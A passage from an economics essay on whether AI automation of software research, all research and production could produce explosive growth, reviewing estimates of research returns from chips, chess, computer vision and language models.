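years. With initial growth of 10 per cent a year, that is 20 years if m is 0.5 and 200 years if m is 0.05. An economy can therefore be past the threshold for an explosion and still take a very long time to explode.

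### Better software on fixed hardware

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and its AI systems do all the research on their own software. Let A be the efficiency of that software. When A doubles, each AI researcher needs half as much computing power, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Research effort is then A times the amount of hardware, H, and the idea production function becomes

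growth rate of A = θ (A × H)^λ A^(−β) = constant × A^(λ − β)

Here m is λ − β, which is positive when λ is greater than β, that is, when r is above 1. Each doubling of technology doubles research effort, and each doubling of effort eventually yields r doublings of technology. If r is above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

How quickly growth accelerates or slows depends on λ as well as r, because λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r). Suppose r is 2 and software efficiency initially doubles every year. In the equation, efficiency becomes infinite in about three years if λ is 1, and in about 14 years if λ is 0.2. If r is 0.8 and λ is 1, the growth rate instead halves each time software becomes 16 times as efficient.

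The relevant r here is the one for software efficiency, not the 0.32 for US productivity, because a 1 per cent rise in TFP does not let the same chips run 1 per cent more researchers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite evidence that r for software is above 1, though they note that this evidence leaves out other inputs and ideas borrowed from other fields.

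They also point out that research may need information from the wider economy, such as data on how people do their jobs. A million AI researchers could run short of this information. The scarce input would then grow with output rather than with software efficiency, and the higher threshold for software would no longer apply.

An explosion in software would not necessarily make the whole economy explode either. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an AI system whose ability at cognitive tasks becomes unlimited. If production also requires physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest. Output explodes only if the system also finds ways to improve physical work without limit.

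### Automated research with human production

Now suppose AI automates research in every field and businesses pay for it out of current output, while the production of goods and services still needs people. Output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is TFP, K is capital, L is a fixed number of workers, and 1 − α is labour's share of income, about 0.6. The threshold follows in four steps:

1. If people invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows as fast as output.
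2. Replacing K with Y in the equation shows that output is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). A 1 per cent rise in TFP therefore raises output by about 1.67 per cent in the long run, because some of the extra output pays for more machines.
3. If businesses spend a constant share of output on automated research, research effort also grows in proportion to A^(1/(1−α)).
4. The idea production function then becomes

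growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Trammell and Korinek derive the same condition. Growth is explosive if λ/(1−α) is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than the labour share. With λ = 1, β times the labour share must be below 1. For the United States this product is 3.1 × 0.6, or about 1.9, so automating research alone would not make growth explosive.

Automated research could make people much richer even without making growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. The calculation relies on a rough estimate of how much computation the brain does, but it shows that research effort could grow much faster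 than output for some years.

If such a burst raised TFP growth to 10 per cent a year, and capital kept pace, growth would fall to about 4 per cent after ten years and 1 per cent after 50, but the gain in the level of technology would last. In this economy, a permanent tenfold increase in the share of output spent on research would eventually make TFP about five times as high as it would otherwise be, and income about 15 times as high.

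The result holds only if r is below 0.6, which is less certain than it would seem from the central estimate of 0.32. With the β of 1.9 that allows for less able researchers and worse institutions, β times the labour share is 1.1, just above the level at which growth would explode. If the effects of those two causes were 50% larger, the product would be about 0.8, and growth would explode. The realistic range for r is 0.2 to 0.8, which includes values above the threshold, although most of the evidence puts r below it.

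If research still needs people and machines contribute only half of λ, r has to be above 1.2 instead of 0.6 for growth to become explosive. If AI also takes over some production, the labour share falls, and so does the threshold. With fully automated research and an r of 0.32, growth would become explosive once the labour share fell below 32 per cent. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that a singularity doesn't require machines to do every task, provided they can compensate well enough for a shortage of people in the remaining ones.

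### TFP or labour-augmenting technology

Many growth models measure technology by how much it multiplies the work of each person. With B as this labour-augmenting technology, output is

Y = K^α × (B × L)^(1−α)

This is the same economy as before, with B equal to A^(1/(1−α)). Technology measured as B grows 1.67 times as fast as TFP, so r is larger by the same factor and β is smaller. The threshold also changes, because output now rises in proportion to technology in the long run.

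| Measure of technology | β | r | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Labour-augmenting | 1.9 | 0.54 | 1 |

Comparing an r for TFP with a threshold of 1 makes an explosion look further away than it is. Trammell and Korinek seem to do this. Their production function uses labour-augmenting technology, for which the threshold is 1, but they compare that threshold with an r of about one third from Bloom and colleagues, who measured TFP. Their conclusion that automated research alone would not cause an explosion still holds, but r would have to roughly double, rather than triple, to change it.

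The difference also affects growth below the threshold. If the population grows at rate n and λ is 1, automating research raises long-run technology growth from rn to rn/(1 − r), where r is measured in labour-augmenting units. With Trammell and Korinek's value of one third, growth rises from 0.33n to 0.5n. With the converted value of 0.54, it more than doubles, from 0.54n to about 1.2n.

Fernald and Jones's r of 0.38 needs no conversion because it is already based on labour-augmenting technology, so we should compare it directly with 1. By that estimate, an explosion is further away than in the table.

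### Automated production

If AI and robots can do all the work of producing goods as well as all the research, output becomes

Y = A × K

A shortage of workers no longer limits what capital can produce, so doubling the number of machines doubles output, including the output of new machines. Even with fixed technology, capital grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the share of output invested times A, minus the depreciation rate. The labour share is zero, so the condition that r exceed the labour share becomes r > 0.

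To see why a high β doesn't prevent the explosion, ignore depreciation and write the two growth rates as

growth rate of K = s × A

growth rate of A = constant × K^λ × A^(−β)

where s is the share of output that people invest. Better technology makes capital grow faster, and more capital pays for more research. Both equations hold along a path on which A is proportional to K^(λ/(1+β)). On that path,

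growth rate of K = constant × K^(λ/(1+β))

The exponent is positive for any λ above zero, however large β is. If β is 3.1 and λ is 1, keeping growth constant takes 8.6 times as much research after each doubling of technology, but capital grows about 17-fold during that doubling, so growth speeds up. Trammell and Korinek therefore conclude that growth is hyperbolic whatever β is.

The value of β still affects the timing. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the exponent is 0.24, so if capital initially grows at 10 per cent a year, the equation reaches infinity in about 41 years. With λ = 0.2 and β = 1, which fit the US productivity record about as well, it takes a century.

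| What AI automates | What limits research effort | Condition for an explosion | Do the estimates meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research, on fixed hardware | Software efficiency | r for software above 1 | Possibly |
| All research | Output, which still needs workers | r for TFP above the labour share, about 0.6 | Probably not |
| All research and production | Output, which needs only machines | r above 0 | Yes |

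The thresholds differ because each case replaces people to a different extent with machines and computing power, which investment can increase. Investment can't directly increase the population. Where people remain necessary, better technology has to make up for their fixed number, so explosive growth requires a higher r.

People were once closer to an accumulable input. Trammell and Korinek note that the model for fully automated production also describes a world in which population rises in proportion to output. The economist Michael Kremer used such a model in 1993 to explain why population growth sped up over the million years before modern growth. This is some evidence that the feedback can occur, though it was very slow and ended when higher incomes no longer led people to have larger families.

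In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) credit Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), among other economists, with highlighting that growth could become explosive when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Several technologies at once

In practice, AI may automate some research in several fields before it fully automates any of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips let software companies run more AI researchers, which may help design better chips. This technological loop works alongside the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

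A simplified version of such a model shows how little automation this might take. Let effective computing power be the product of software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips, which is a constant share of output. Suppose it rises by 1 per cent. If AI does a fraction f of hardware research, hardware efficiency eventually rises by f × r per cent, which increases effective computing power again. Software works in the same way. Elsewhere, automated research raises TFP, which affects output by a factor of 1/(labour share), and automated production raises output directly. Growth explodes if these further increases add up to more than 1 per cent:

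(f × r for hardware) + (f × r for software) + (f × r for TFP / labour share) + (f for production) > 1

The r for chip density was about 5, and we take 1 as a round number for software. Hardware research alone then passes the threshold when f is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Hardware and software together pass it at 1/6, or 17 per cent. With an r of 0.32 for TFP and a labour share of 0.6, automation everywhere passes it at 1/7.5, or 13 per cent.

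Most of the effect comes from hardware, so the thresholds depend heavily on how we measure progress in chips. If we use TFP in the semiconductor industry instead of the number of transistors, r is about 2.7 and the thresholds in the simplified version rise to 37 per cent for hardware research alone, 27 per cent for hardware and software, and 19 per cent for automation everywhere.

Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulation uses parameters based on trends in AI progress and produces a singularity within six years. In the simplified version, the left-hand side of the condition is 1 for software plus about 0.3 for everything else, which is enough for an explosion. If r for software were 0.5, the total would be about 0.8, and growth would not explode.

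The simulated time to an explosion is only six years partly because AI has been improving quickly. A high initial growth rate shortens this time even when the economy is only slightly past the threshold. But the simulation takes the automation as given, so it does not predict when AI will be able to do all software research.

### Tasks that are hard to automate

These partial-automation thresholds assume that large amounts of automated work can make up for a shortage of human work, or in economists' terms, that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks that machines cannot do become bottlenecks. Suppose AI designs a thousand times as many drugs, but doctors can test no more of them than before. The number of approved drugs might rise because the candidates are better, but it would not rise a thousandfold.

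Aghion, Jones and Jones show that if the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is below 1 and β is above zero, automating a fixed share of those tasks has only a level effect. Research speeds up for a time, then depends on the number of people doing the remaining tasks. In this case, crossing a threshold such as 20 per cent does not make growth explosive.

Jones and Tonetti calculate how much these "weak links" could limit the gains. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

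(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. They suppose that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and by 238 per cent if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations, and they cite another study that estimates an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.5 between capital and labour.

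These figures are for a fixed set of automated tasks. If AI keeps taking over more tasks, people can concentrate on the shrinking number that remain. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, if σ is 0.5, automating 2 per cent of the remaining research tasks every year has the same effect as adding 4 per cent more researchers a year. With λ = 1 and an r of 0.32, that would sustain technology growth of 1.3 per cent a year even if the number of researchers stayed constant.

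Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. If businesses had kept improving their machines but automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of TFP growth since then would not have happened.

They then use these estimates to simulate a future in which AI gradually automates both production and research. In both simulations, the idea production function has λ = 1 and r = 1/3.

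| | AI continues past trends in private business | The whole economy improves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Share of remaining tasks automated each year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | More than 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (explosive above 1) | 0.95 | 2.06 |
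| Outcome if the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero | Faster growth, but no explosion | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the first simulation, income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the explosion takes about 40 years, even though the feedback is twice as strong as explosive growth requires.

Davidson and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's second simulation, growth explodes even with a σ of 0.3, which supports that argument. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore more about how quickly AI will remove weak links than about whether weak links prevent an explosion.

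The first simulation is also very close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback:

(yearly improvement in human work + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial GDP growth

With human work improving by 0.5 per cent a year, an automation rate of 1.7 per cent, a σ of 0.3 and GDP growth of 3 per cent, the strength is just under 1. An automation rate of about 1.75 per cent would bring it to 1. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the strength would be 1.3. With σ at 0.3 and half the automation rate, the strength would be below 0.6.

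Jones and Tonetti's evidence cannot detect such small differences. They obtained the automation rates by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they describe as a heroic measurement. When they halve the automation rate, the estimated gap between the improvement of machines and that of people almost disappears for private business. They also mark the paper as preliminary.

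In both simulations, growth explodes if machines can take over every task, but eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year if people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, such as comforting a confused patient at night or teaching a kindergarten class. In the private-business simulation, these two futures look the same for 75 years, so decades of growth data might not show which one to expect.

### If new products absorb the extra research

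In second-wave growth models, a larger research workforce does not necessarily speed up growth, because researchers spread over more products. Trammell and Korinek consider the case where the growth rate of technology has a ceiling, for example because researchers must finish one experiment before they can design the next, however many colleagues they have. Automating research would then bring growth closer to the ceiling but could not push it above the ceiling.

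If AI also automates production, output growth does accelerate, because output is again A × K. If technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate of capital also rises by 2 per cent a year, from 10 per cent at the start to about 20 per cent after 35 years and 40 per cent after 70. This is a Type I explosion. Output becomes enormous but remains finite at every date, because faster output growth does not speed up technology.

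In other models of this kind, profits limit the pace of research. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to sell the product for some time before a competitor improves on it. If AI produced improvements almost continuously, that time would shrink towards zero, and so would the reward for investing. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe a case in which inventions need an automated step and a human step. Speeding up the automated step makes the human step less profitable, which can slow growth or even end it.

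These results depend on products, technical ceilings or competition continuing to limit research after AI automates it. If AI multiplied research effort while the number of products stayed the same, growth would become explosive more easily in second-wave models without a ceiling than in semi-endogenous ones. These second-wave models assume that β is 0, so any λ above 0 would be enough for explosive growth.

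### Physical limits

No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so a singularity in one of these equations means that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it. Scarce natural resources are an obvious candidate.

In the simplest version, resources act like a small remaining share of human labour. They receive less than 5 per cent of income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If that share stayed at 5 per cent in a fully automated economy, r would have to exceed 0.05, instead of 0, for growth to be explosive. Nearly every estimate of r is above 0.05.

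If machines cannot easily compensate for scarce resources, the share of income going to resources will rise as output grows. Growth can keep accelerating until that share reaches r. If r is 0.32, resources would have to receive about a third of income before growth began to slow. After that, output could grow only as fast as people or machines found ways to use resources more efficiently. If the number of possible technologies is also finite, β must eventually rise without limit, and technological progress will stop.

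Some important processes may reach their limits much earlier. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency has improved only modestly and cannot exceed a limit set by thermodynamics. Economic growth has not accelerated despite the progress in computing.

The limit on total energy use is much further away. According to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite, sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If energy use grew at 30 per cent a year, it would reach that rate in a little over 30 years.

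## Are the returns higher in computer hardware and AI software?

The thresholds for partial automation were low because they were calculated with an r of about 5 for chip density and a round figure of 1 for software, compared with about 0.3 for US productivity. The evidence on software comes from a chess program, image recognition and a few other fields, and it doesn't settle whether software's r is above or below 1.

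The estimates of β are about 3.1 for the whole economy, 1 for AI software and 0.2 for chips. A doubling of technology therefore cuts research productivity by 88 per cent in the whole economy, 50 per cent in AI software and 13 per cent in chips.

### Why fast-moving fields have high returns

The table gives estimates of r for the US economy, for chips and for five kinds of software that Erdil and colleagues studied, each found by simply dividing one growth rate by another. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest animal feed that meets nutritional requirements.

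| Field | Period | Growth of technology, per cent a year | Growth of research effort, per cent a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy (TFP) | 1948–2014 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 0.27 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 35 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 55 | 23 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 92 | 64 | 1.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 76 | 46 | 1.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 35 | 8 | 4.2 |
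| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11 | 7 | 1.5 |

Research effort grew only 1.3 times as fast for chips as for the US economy, but technology grew about 25 times as fast. So nearly all of the difference in r comes from faster technological progress in chips.

Computer vision shows that a field can have a high r and still need many more researchers. At the rates in the table, the efficiency of vision software rose about 10,000-fold in a decade, while the number of authors publishing on it rose nearly 600-fold. With λ = 1, research productivity fell by the same factor, compared with a factor of 41 for the US economy over about seven decades. But r is about 1.5, because each doubling of authors went with one and a half doublings of efficiency.

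The growth in authors partly reflects how new the field was. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of researchers in a young field grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. If vision software also benefited from research in older, slower-growing fields, the true research input grew more slowly than the author count, and r is higher than the estimate based on that count.

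The estimate of r also depends on the unit of measurement. If the usefulness of a chip rose only with the square root of its transistor density, r would be about 2.6 instead of 5.1. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a measure that we would expect to grow exponentially when research effort does. This rules out some measures, but it doesn't settle the choice between transistor density and its square root, because if one grows exponentially, so does the other. For a feedback loop in software, the most useful unit is the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can run.

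### Computer chess

Stockfish is an open-source chess program that developers have updated frequently since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measure research effort by the number of tests its testing platform completes each day. They measure progress by playing strength, which they convert into savings in computing power. A gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players, is equivalent to doubling the computing power. They have 255 observations of efficiency.

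The estimates are 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r. The standard error of r is 0.15, so an approximate 95 per cent interval runs from 0.53 to 1.12. The model allows for jumps because the program improved abruptly in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

Dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times as high. This treats efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year as permanent, but the fitted equation implies that growth was slowing. Growth in testing raised the rate of progress by about 9 per cent a year (0.39 × 23), while rising difficulty lowered it by about 26 per cent a year (0.48 × 55). If testing kept growing at 23 per cent a year, efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 19 per cent.

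The chess data give better evidence than US productivity data that research effort matters. If testing had no effect, evidence this strong for an effect would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time. However, when Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data, it predicted the rest only slightly better than a model without research effort. Developers may also run more tests when improvements look promising, which could bias the estimates in either direction.

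Epoch AI, the research institute where Erdil and his co-authors worked, summarizes these results in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and gives chess more weight than other software because its data are the best. Another advantage of chess is that its efficiency measure concerns running a program rather than training one. But designing a chess program may be a poor guide to AI research, and a count of tests measures experiments rather than the number of people working on the program.

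### AI fields with less data

For the other four kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing on each subject and used Bayesian estimation.

| Field | What efficiency measures | Central estimate of r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computing power needed for training | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
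| Reinforcement learning | Experience needed to learn a task | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Computing power needed to solve a problem | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Computing power needed to solve a problem | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is also the least direct, because Erdil and colleagues assumed that software efficiency doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law. They based this assumption on a study of SAT solvers, which had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware.

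A single average rate of progress cannot show whether progress was slowing, as it was in chess. The central estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are very close to those from simple division. If division overstated r for computer vision by as much as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5. We have no evidence that it did, but we cannot rule it out with these data.

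In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Ho and Whitfill again measured research effort by the number of authors publishing in each field. For language models, they measured progress by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance, which they assumed fell by two-thirds every year.

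The 90 per cent interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues do not label the other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. The first is probably for computer vision and the second for reinforcement learning, since they resemble the intervals in the table. None of the intervals accounts for the possibility that the number of authors is a poor measure of research effort.

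Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They then assume that AI takes over all AI research and that nothing else limits progress. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months at the start, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

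This timing depends heavily on λ, which the data barely constrain. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the flow of ideas, the opposite of what crowding would cause. If λ were 0.4, as in chess, and r were still 1.4, the tenfold acceleration would take about four and a half years.

### Better software or more computing power?

AI researchers measure software efficiency as a residual, much as economists measure TFP: they attribute to better software any improvement that extra computing power does not explain. Because developers increased computing power and improved software at the same time, researchers can easily credit software with gains that needed more computing power.

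Some innovations help large models much more than small ones. Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared an older language model design with the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times as large. Extrapolating to a training run of 10^23 calculations, far smaller than those used for the largest recent models, gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, most of it from only two innovations. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so the exact number is very uncertain.

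Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use an extreme example to show how this could mislead us. Suppose

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is computing power. If both start at 1,000, capability is 1 million. Raising A alone to 10,000 adds nothing. Raising both to 10,000 increases capability a hundredfold, and the usual method would credit a factor of ten to software. An estimate of r from such data would be far too high for a future in which AI improves algorithms but the number of chips stays the same.

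Researchers may have concentrated on ideas that work at large scale because they expected computing power to keep growing. If it stopped growing, they might look for different ideas. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility, which would make the bias smaller, but nobody has measured how many such ideas exist.

Better data could also explain much of the progress. One technique, distillation, trains a small model on the output of a larger one. In an example from Epoch AI, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of the computing power for training. The apparent efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold depends on the larger model already existing, so distillation wouldn't help a developer train a more capable model with the same chips.

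Other evidence suggests that this estimate of r is too low. The Epoch AI review's best guess is that software efficiency now improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho and Whitfill used a threefold rate for language models. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, the tenfold rate would roughly double r, since ln(10)/ln(3) is 2.1. But part of the increase from threefold to tenfold may be recent, and it would be wrong to combine that part with the growth of research effort in earlier years.

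It is unclear whether these corrections raise or lower r overall. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI review, came to think an explosion driven by software alone was less likely than he had believed, though still possible.

### Training, running and uncounted research

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Most estimates for AI instead measure how much computing power it takes to train a model. If a developer halves the computing power needed for training, it can train a more capable model, but it cannot necessarily run twice as many copies.

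Chan and colleagues show that the same threshold applies to training efficiency if the research a model can do rises in proportion to its training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. If doubling training efficiency were worth only 41 per cent more researchers, r would have to exceed 2. If more capable models could make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could, the threshold might be below 1.

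The cost of running a model at a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, but running efficiency may still be improving faster than training efficiency. Nobody has separately estimated r for running efficiency, so the direction of this error is unknown.

Most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's main training run, including better tools for using it. Chan and colleagues expect this omission to make r too low. The bias could be smaller than it seems, because developers have also put much more effort into this work, and that effort belongs in the denominator of r.

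Counting the authors in a field leaves out research in neighbouring fields, such as the vision research that language-model developers borrow from. This makes r too high if the neighbouring research grew faster than the research we count, and too low if it grew more slowly. The count also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which has grown very quickly. This omission makes r too high for predicting the effect of adding researchers while the number of chips stays fixed.

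### An estimate from research spending

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring research effort from what AI companies spend on researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. The growth of research effort is the average growth of these inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. The weights make sense if companies spend efficiently, because a company would then spend twice as much on an input that contributes twice as much to research.

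Suppose a company spends a third of its research budget on people and two-thirds on computing power. If its staff doubles every year and its computing power grows 3.3-fold, its research effort grows about 2.8-fold. If software efficiency triples every year, r is about 1.1. Counting only the staff would give an r of 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues do not know the spending shares, so they assume that all research inputs triple every year. This matches the threefold growth in software efficiency and gives an r of exactly 1, so the value is closer to an assumption than a new estimate. The assumed tripling may also be out of date, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in research effort would lower r unless software progress also sped up.

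They then ask how much a more capable AI system must raise research productivity for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Judging from past models, training must become about 15 per cent more efficient to raise the index by one point. With an r of 1, that requires about 15 per cent more research effort. Progress therefore keeps accelerating if each extra point makes research more than 15 per cent more productive, because each improvement then adds more effective research effort than the next one requires.

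Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, and the company's later Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, if AI gave no benefit at the start of the period. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent per point.

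The next table shows how the 15 per cent threshold changes with the rate of software progress, if research inputs still triple every year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold progress, the 9 per cent estimate would be above the threshold, but the 4 per cent estimate would still be below it. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. So the calculation doesn't clearly show whether AI progress is already sustaining its own acceleration.

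To improve these estimates, AI companies would need to publish:

- the computing power used to train models since 2024, and how efficiency gains differ between small and large models;
- how much they spend on researchers, data, experiments and running AI systems for research, and how fast each is growing;
- how much AI contributes to research, such as the share of technical advances it produces or the results of controlled trials with more capable models.

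Data on how much companies spend running AI researchers would be especially informative, because Cunningham and colleagues found none. They cite older work implying that one point of capability is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Even at 30 per cent, each point would raise total research effort by 15 per cent only if about half of a company's research spending went on running AI researchers.

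## Do estimates from human researchers carry over to AI researchers?

The economy-wide estimates of r are all based on research done by people. The simplest way to predict the effect of automated research is to put AI systems into the same equation, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They conclude that AI could deliver about three centuries of technological progress in ten years. That conclusion depends heavily on assumptions about AI researchers that cannot be tested with data on human researchers.

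### Putting AI into the human equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so r is 0.31. Their decade begins when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before automation, research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, so technology grows by 0.31 × 4, or 1.25 per cent.
2. In their conservative scenario, AI software becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year and the computing power for running it doubles. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold in a decade.
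3. With technology starting at 1, the idea production function gives A^2.4 = 1 + 2.4 × 0.0125 × (the integral of 5^(0.75t) over ten years), which is about 4,340.
4. Taking the 2.4th root gives A ≈ 33.

TFP is then 33 times as high after ten years, a rise that would take about 280 years at 1.25 per cent growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a rise of about 50 times and more than 300 years of progress. The difference probably comes from how they solved the equation. If we solve it in yearly steps, using each year's final level of effort, we get a rise of 49 times.

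The assumed growth in effort is reasonable at first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of how fast AI software becomes more efficient at a fixed task and also gets about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

It is harder to believe that this pace would last for ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year, which is a 20-fold improvement in a decade. The other 50-fold would have to come from higher spending. A rapidly growing economy could afford that, but then the projection partly assumes the growth it is meant to explain. If spending stayed constant, effort would grow 3.4-fold a year and TFP would still rise 11-fold. (Later in the essay they describe the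 conservative scenario as a ten billion-fold increase in effort, which contradicts their own table.)

The form of the equation matters much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider an alternative, which they credit to Philip Trammell:

growth rate of A = θ × ln(R)

Each doubling of research effort now adds the same number of percentage points to growth. They reason that a growing research force first does the work that many people can do at once, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that must run one after another. With units set so that 1 per cent more effort initially raises growth by 0.75 per cent, as before, a 10 million-fold increase in effort multiplies growth by only 13, from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year in their example. They accept that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then unclear, especially if ideas also get harder to find.

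The table applies the same 10 million-fold rise in effort to five versions of the equation, all starting from 1.25 per cent growth.

| Idea production function | TFP after ten years | Equivalent years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 33 times as high | 280 |
| λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 54 times as high | 320 |
| λ = 0.2, β = 1 | 1.9 times as high | 50 |
| Logarithm of effort, β = 0 | 2.4 times as high | 70 |
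| Logarithm of effort, β = 2.4 | 1.6 times as high | 40 |

The second and third versions fit the US productivity record about equally well, but with this surge in effort, the second gives 320 years of progress and the third only 50.

### What counts as one researcher?

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of people who could make the same contribution while working remotely. They assume that effort grows in line with the number of AI systems running. This measure combines speed, quality and quantity into a single number, though each may affect research differently.

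With λ = 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers produce about 32 times as many ideas. If nothing else held up the work, the same number of researchers thinking a hundred times as fast would produce a hundred times as many, because a researcher who finishes one project before choosing the next has no reason to repeat it. A λ estimated from human researchers would therefore understate the gain from speed. But if each step requires a three-month experiment, faster thinking achieves much less.

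Researchers' quality is harder to convert into a headcount. Tadepalli points out that under the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. If he is right, running more copies of a mediocre AI system adds less than the equation predicts. By the same reasoning, a system better than any human researcher could make discoveries that no number of people could. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of players who voted on each move.

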